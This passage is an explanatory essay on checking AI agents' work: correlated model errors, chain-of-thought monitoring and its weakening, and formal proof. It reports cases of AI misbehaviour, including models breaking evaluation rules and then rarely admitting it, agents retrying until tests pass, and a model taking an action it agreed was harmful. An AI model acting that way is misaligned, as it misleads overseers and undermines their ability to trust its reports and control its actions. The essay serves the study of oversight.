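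Running two programs can be useful even if the system cannot tell which one is faulty, as long as it can stop safely when they disagree. Knight and Leveson describe the slat and flap controls of the Airbus A310, which disconnected when two programs disagreed for long enough, and a Swedish railway system that turned its signals red when its programs disagreed. An agent could similarly hold an action whenever two reviewers disagree, but this would not catch an error that both reviewers make.

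### Language models that make the same mistakes

*Reliability via N-version programming?* (Shape of Code, 2026) reports that language models have made extra versions of a program cheap to produce, and that people have started to experiment with them again. Whether the extra versions are worthwhile depends on how similar the models' errors are.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. In one dataset, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. In another, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Chance is a low baseline, since one wrong option is often more plausible than the others. An error in the answer key would also make two correct models appear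 to share a mistake.

Choosing a reviewer from another company helped only slightly. In the first dataset, after adjusting for accuracy, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers about two percentage points more often than two models from different companies. An increase of one standard deviation in either model's accuracy raised this agreement by more than five points. If that pattern has continued, the best current models may share more of their remaining errors than the older models in the study did.

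Shared errors make agreement between models weaker evidence that an answer is correct. Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If their errors are independent and evenly spread across the wrong options, only about 2% of their shared answers are wrong. If both are wrong on 12% of questions instead of 4%, and they choose the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, about 9% of their shared answers are wrong. The 12% is illustrative, because Kim and colleagues mainly measure how often models agree when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong.

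Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers as the standard for judging other models. The judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had given the same wrong answer. The overstatement was greater for models from the judge's own company or family.

Reviewers can also miss the same things because they received the same instruction. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, gave four models 64 written radiology cases, each containing a lung nodule and a separate life-threatening finding. The models mentioned the dangerous finding almost every time when told to report everything significant, but in only 8% to 53% of cases when told to provide a detailed work-up of the nodule. In a trial with 24 scenarios, a separate review with an open-ended question restored every finding that the first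 answer had left out. The trial was too small to show that such a review never misses anything, but the result suggests that a second reviewer should get a different question as well as, or even instead of, a different model.

### Reading the model's reasoning

Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, described this text as a new but fragile opportunity for oversight. Later that year, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reported that monitoring the reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone.

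The reasoning is more like a partial record of how the model reached its answer than a second measurement, because both come from the same model. If the agent in the billing task had written that it was leaving out refunds because the tests did not include any, a reader would have learned of a defect that the test results did not show. Reasoning that looks sound is weaker evidence, since a model that has misread the brief can reason soundly from its misreading.

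The record of a model's reasoning may also leave out what influenced its answer. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers gave two models hints about test answers. When a hint changed the answer, one model mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time and the other 39%, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), a Brazilian news report. Exame adds that researchers later found a hint can shape the written steps without being named in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that had failed the hint test counted as faithful by other measures.

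Extra text can also make a reviewer worse. In a security simulation by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed the work of the earlier GPT-6 Astra. Exame reports that the reviewer missed 19% of the records containing a violation when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. More evidence can't make an ideal observer less accurate, so the extra misses must have come from how the reviewer used the text. OpenAI did not explain the cause or say how many records there were. AISI warns that models from one family may have similar blind spots. Similarly, the physicians who read an AI's answers gave up correct answers more often when the AI's own sources seemed to support its mistake.

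Visible reasoning is also becoming less reliable as evidence. In early 2026, OpenAI found that models had little control over what they wrote in their reasoning. By November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reported that some kinds of training can increase this control. It also found that models do more without written reasoning as their underlying ability to predict text improves. The researchers call both measures imperfect proxies, but expect more capable models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

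AISI reached a similar view from its own tests of models before release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that let overseers catch undesirable behaviour are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected in May. Neither group's findings show that models intend to hide anything. According to the business magazine Inc. Russia's account of the OpenAI study, models with more control over their reasoning did not always do better in tests of evading a monitor.

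The decline may be partly reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable*, summarised in Bakker and Anwar (2026), proposes an extra stage of training that rewards reasoning for helping a reader predict the model's output. Monitoring improved in all three models whose reasoning the researchers had deliberately made less useful. According to the paper, no training objective can guarantee that a model won't also become better at manipulating its reasoning. Greater consistency between reasoning and output helps a reader see what the model is doing, but it does not make the two independent, because reasoning that always fits the output will also fit it when the output is wrong.

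### When the signal depends on the check

An AI system's output can depend on what its developers rewarded in training and on which checks it has to pass, whereas a blocked pitot probe behaves the same whether or not anyone is watching the display.

This can happen without any intent. Suppose that an agent's first attempts at a program are correct 60% of the time, fail the tests 30% of the time, and pass the tests but are wrong 10% of the time. If it submits its first attempts, the tests expose three-quarters of its faulty programs. If it keeps trying until the tests pass, with the same chances each time, only one submission in seven is faulty, but the tests expose none of them. The code is better on average, but the overseer learns nothing more from seeing that it passed, because the agent submits only programs that pass.

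A model may also pass a test by taking a forbidden shortcut. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that AISI tested five leading models 475 times each, and that every model broke the rules at least once to reach a task's goal. The models often did not mention this in their reasoning. When AISI asked them afterwards, they described what they had done and called it wrong less than half the time. The result, the reasoning and the model's own report could therefore all mislead on the same task. Stronger models did not cheat more often than weaker ones, so AISI attributes the behaviour mainly to training. It does not think the models were trying to deceive anyone.

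Models can sometimes recognise a test, which makes it harder to measure how reliable they are in ordinary use. Exame reports that six OpenAI models wrote that they suspected an evaluation in 57% to 84% of attempts at one test, but in only 5% to 24% of the real coding sessions that OpenAI examined. In OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, models that often reasoned about the test itself respected warnings more in real use than in comparable test cases, contrary to the worry that models behave better in tests. Models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use, so the tests remained useful for comparing models, but a fault rate measured in a test could be too high or too low.

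Errors can also lean in one direction. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that AISI gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 evidence that the targets of its unauthorised actions were real people. The model sometimes wrongly concluded that they were simulated, but it never made a wrong argument that they were real. Averaging several readings reduces random noise but not a bias they all share. The model also agreed that an action would be harmful and then took it anyway. An overseer could at least notice that contradiction by comparing the reasoning with the action.

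### Checks that a sensor does not have

AI work also allows checks that have no equivalent for an airspeed display. The simplest is to run the task again. If a model makes a certain mistake at random in one run out of ten, a run containing the mistake will usually differ from two other runs. If the mistake comes from an ambiguous sentence in the request, all three runs may contain it.

Changing the input is often more informative. In the billing task, a refund should cancel an equal charge, and listing the bills in a different order should not change the total. A tester can check these relations without knowing the correct total. Such checks serve the same purpose as the physical constraints on an ecological display, and they remain useful even if every model makes the same arithmetic mistake. Their independence depends on who chooses them. If the agent that overlooked refunds also writes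 the tests, it will probably omit refunds there too.

Machine-checked proof is stronger still. Someone first uses a formal language such as Lean to state precisely what must be true. A person or an AI model then writes a proof, and a comparatively small program checks that every step follows by fixed rules from accepted assumptions or earlier steps. The program rejects an invalid step even if the explanation around it is persuasive. It is not trained on text, so there is no reason to expect it to make the same mistakes as a language model.

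In the example of the three reviewers, suppose that half of the faults in their shared blind spot would violate a formal specification. Requiring a checked proof that the code meets the specification would block those faults and lower the floor from 5% to 2.5%, which adding reviewers with the same blind spot could not do.

However, the proof shows only that the program meets its specification. If the billing program's specification requires each balance to equal the sum of the charges, a program that ignores refunds meets it. A person therefore has to check that the specification matches what the customer wants. This is usually less work than checking the program, but the 27 programmers' shared misunderstandings show that people can make the same mistakes here too. Much of what agents do also has no exact specification. A proof can establish that a file went only to an approved address, but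 it cannot establish whether the user would have wanted the auditor to see the raw invoice rows unless somebody first states the user's wishes.
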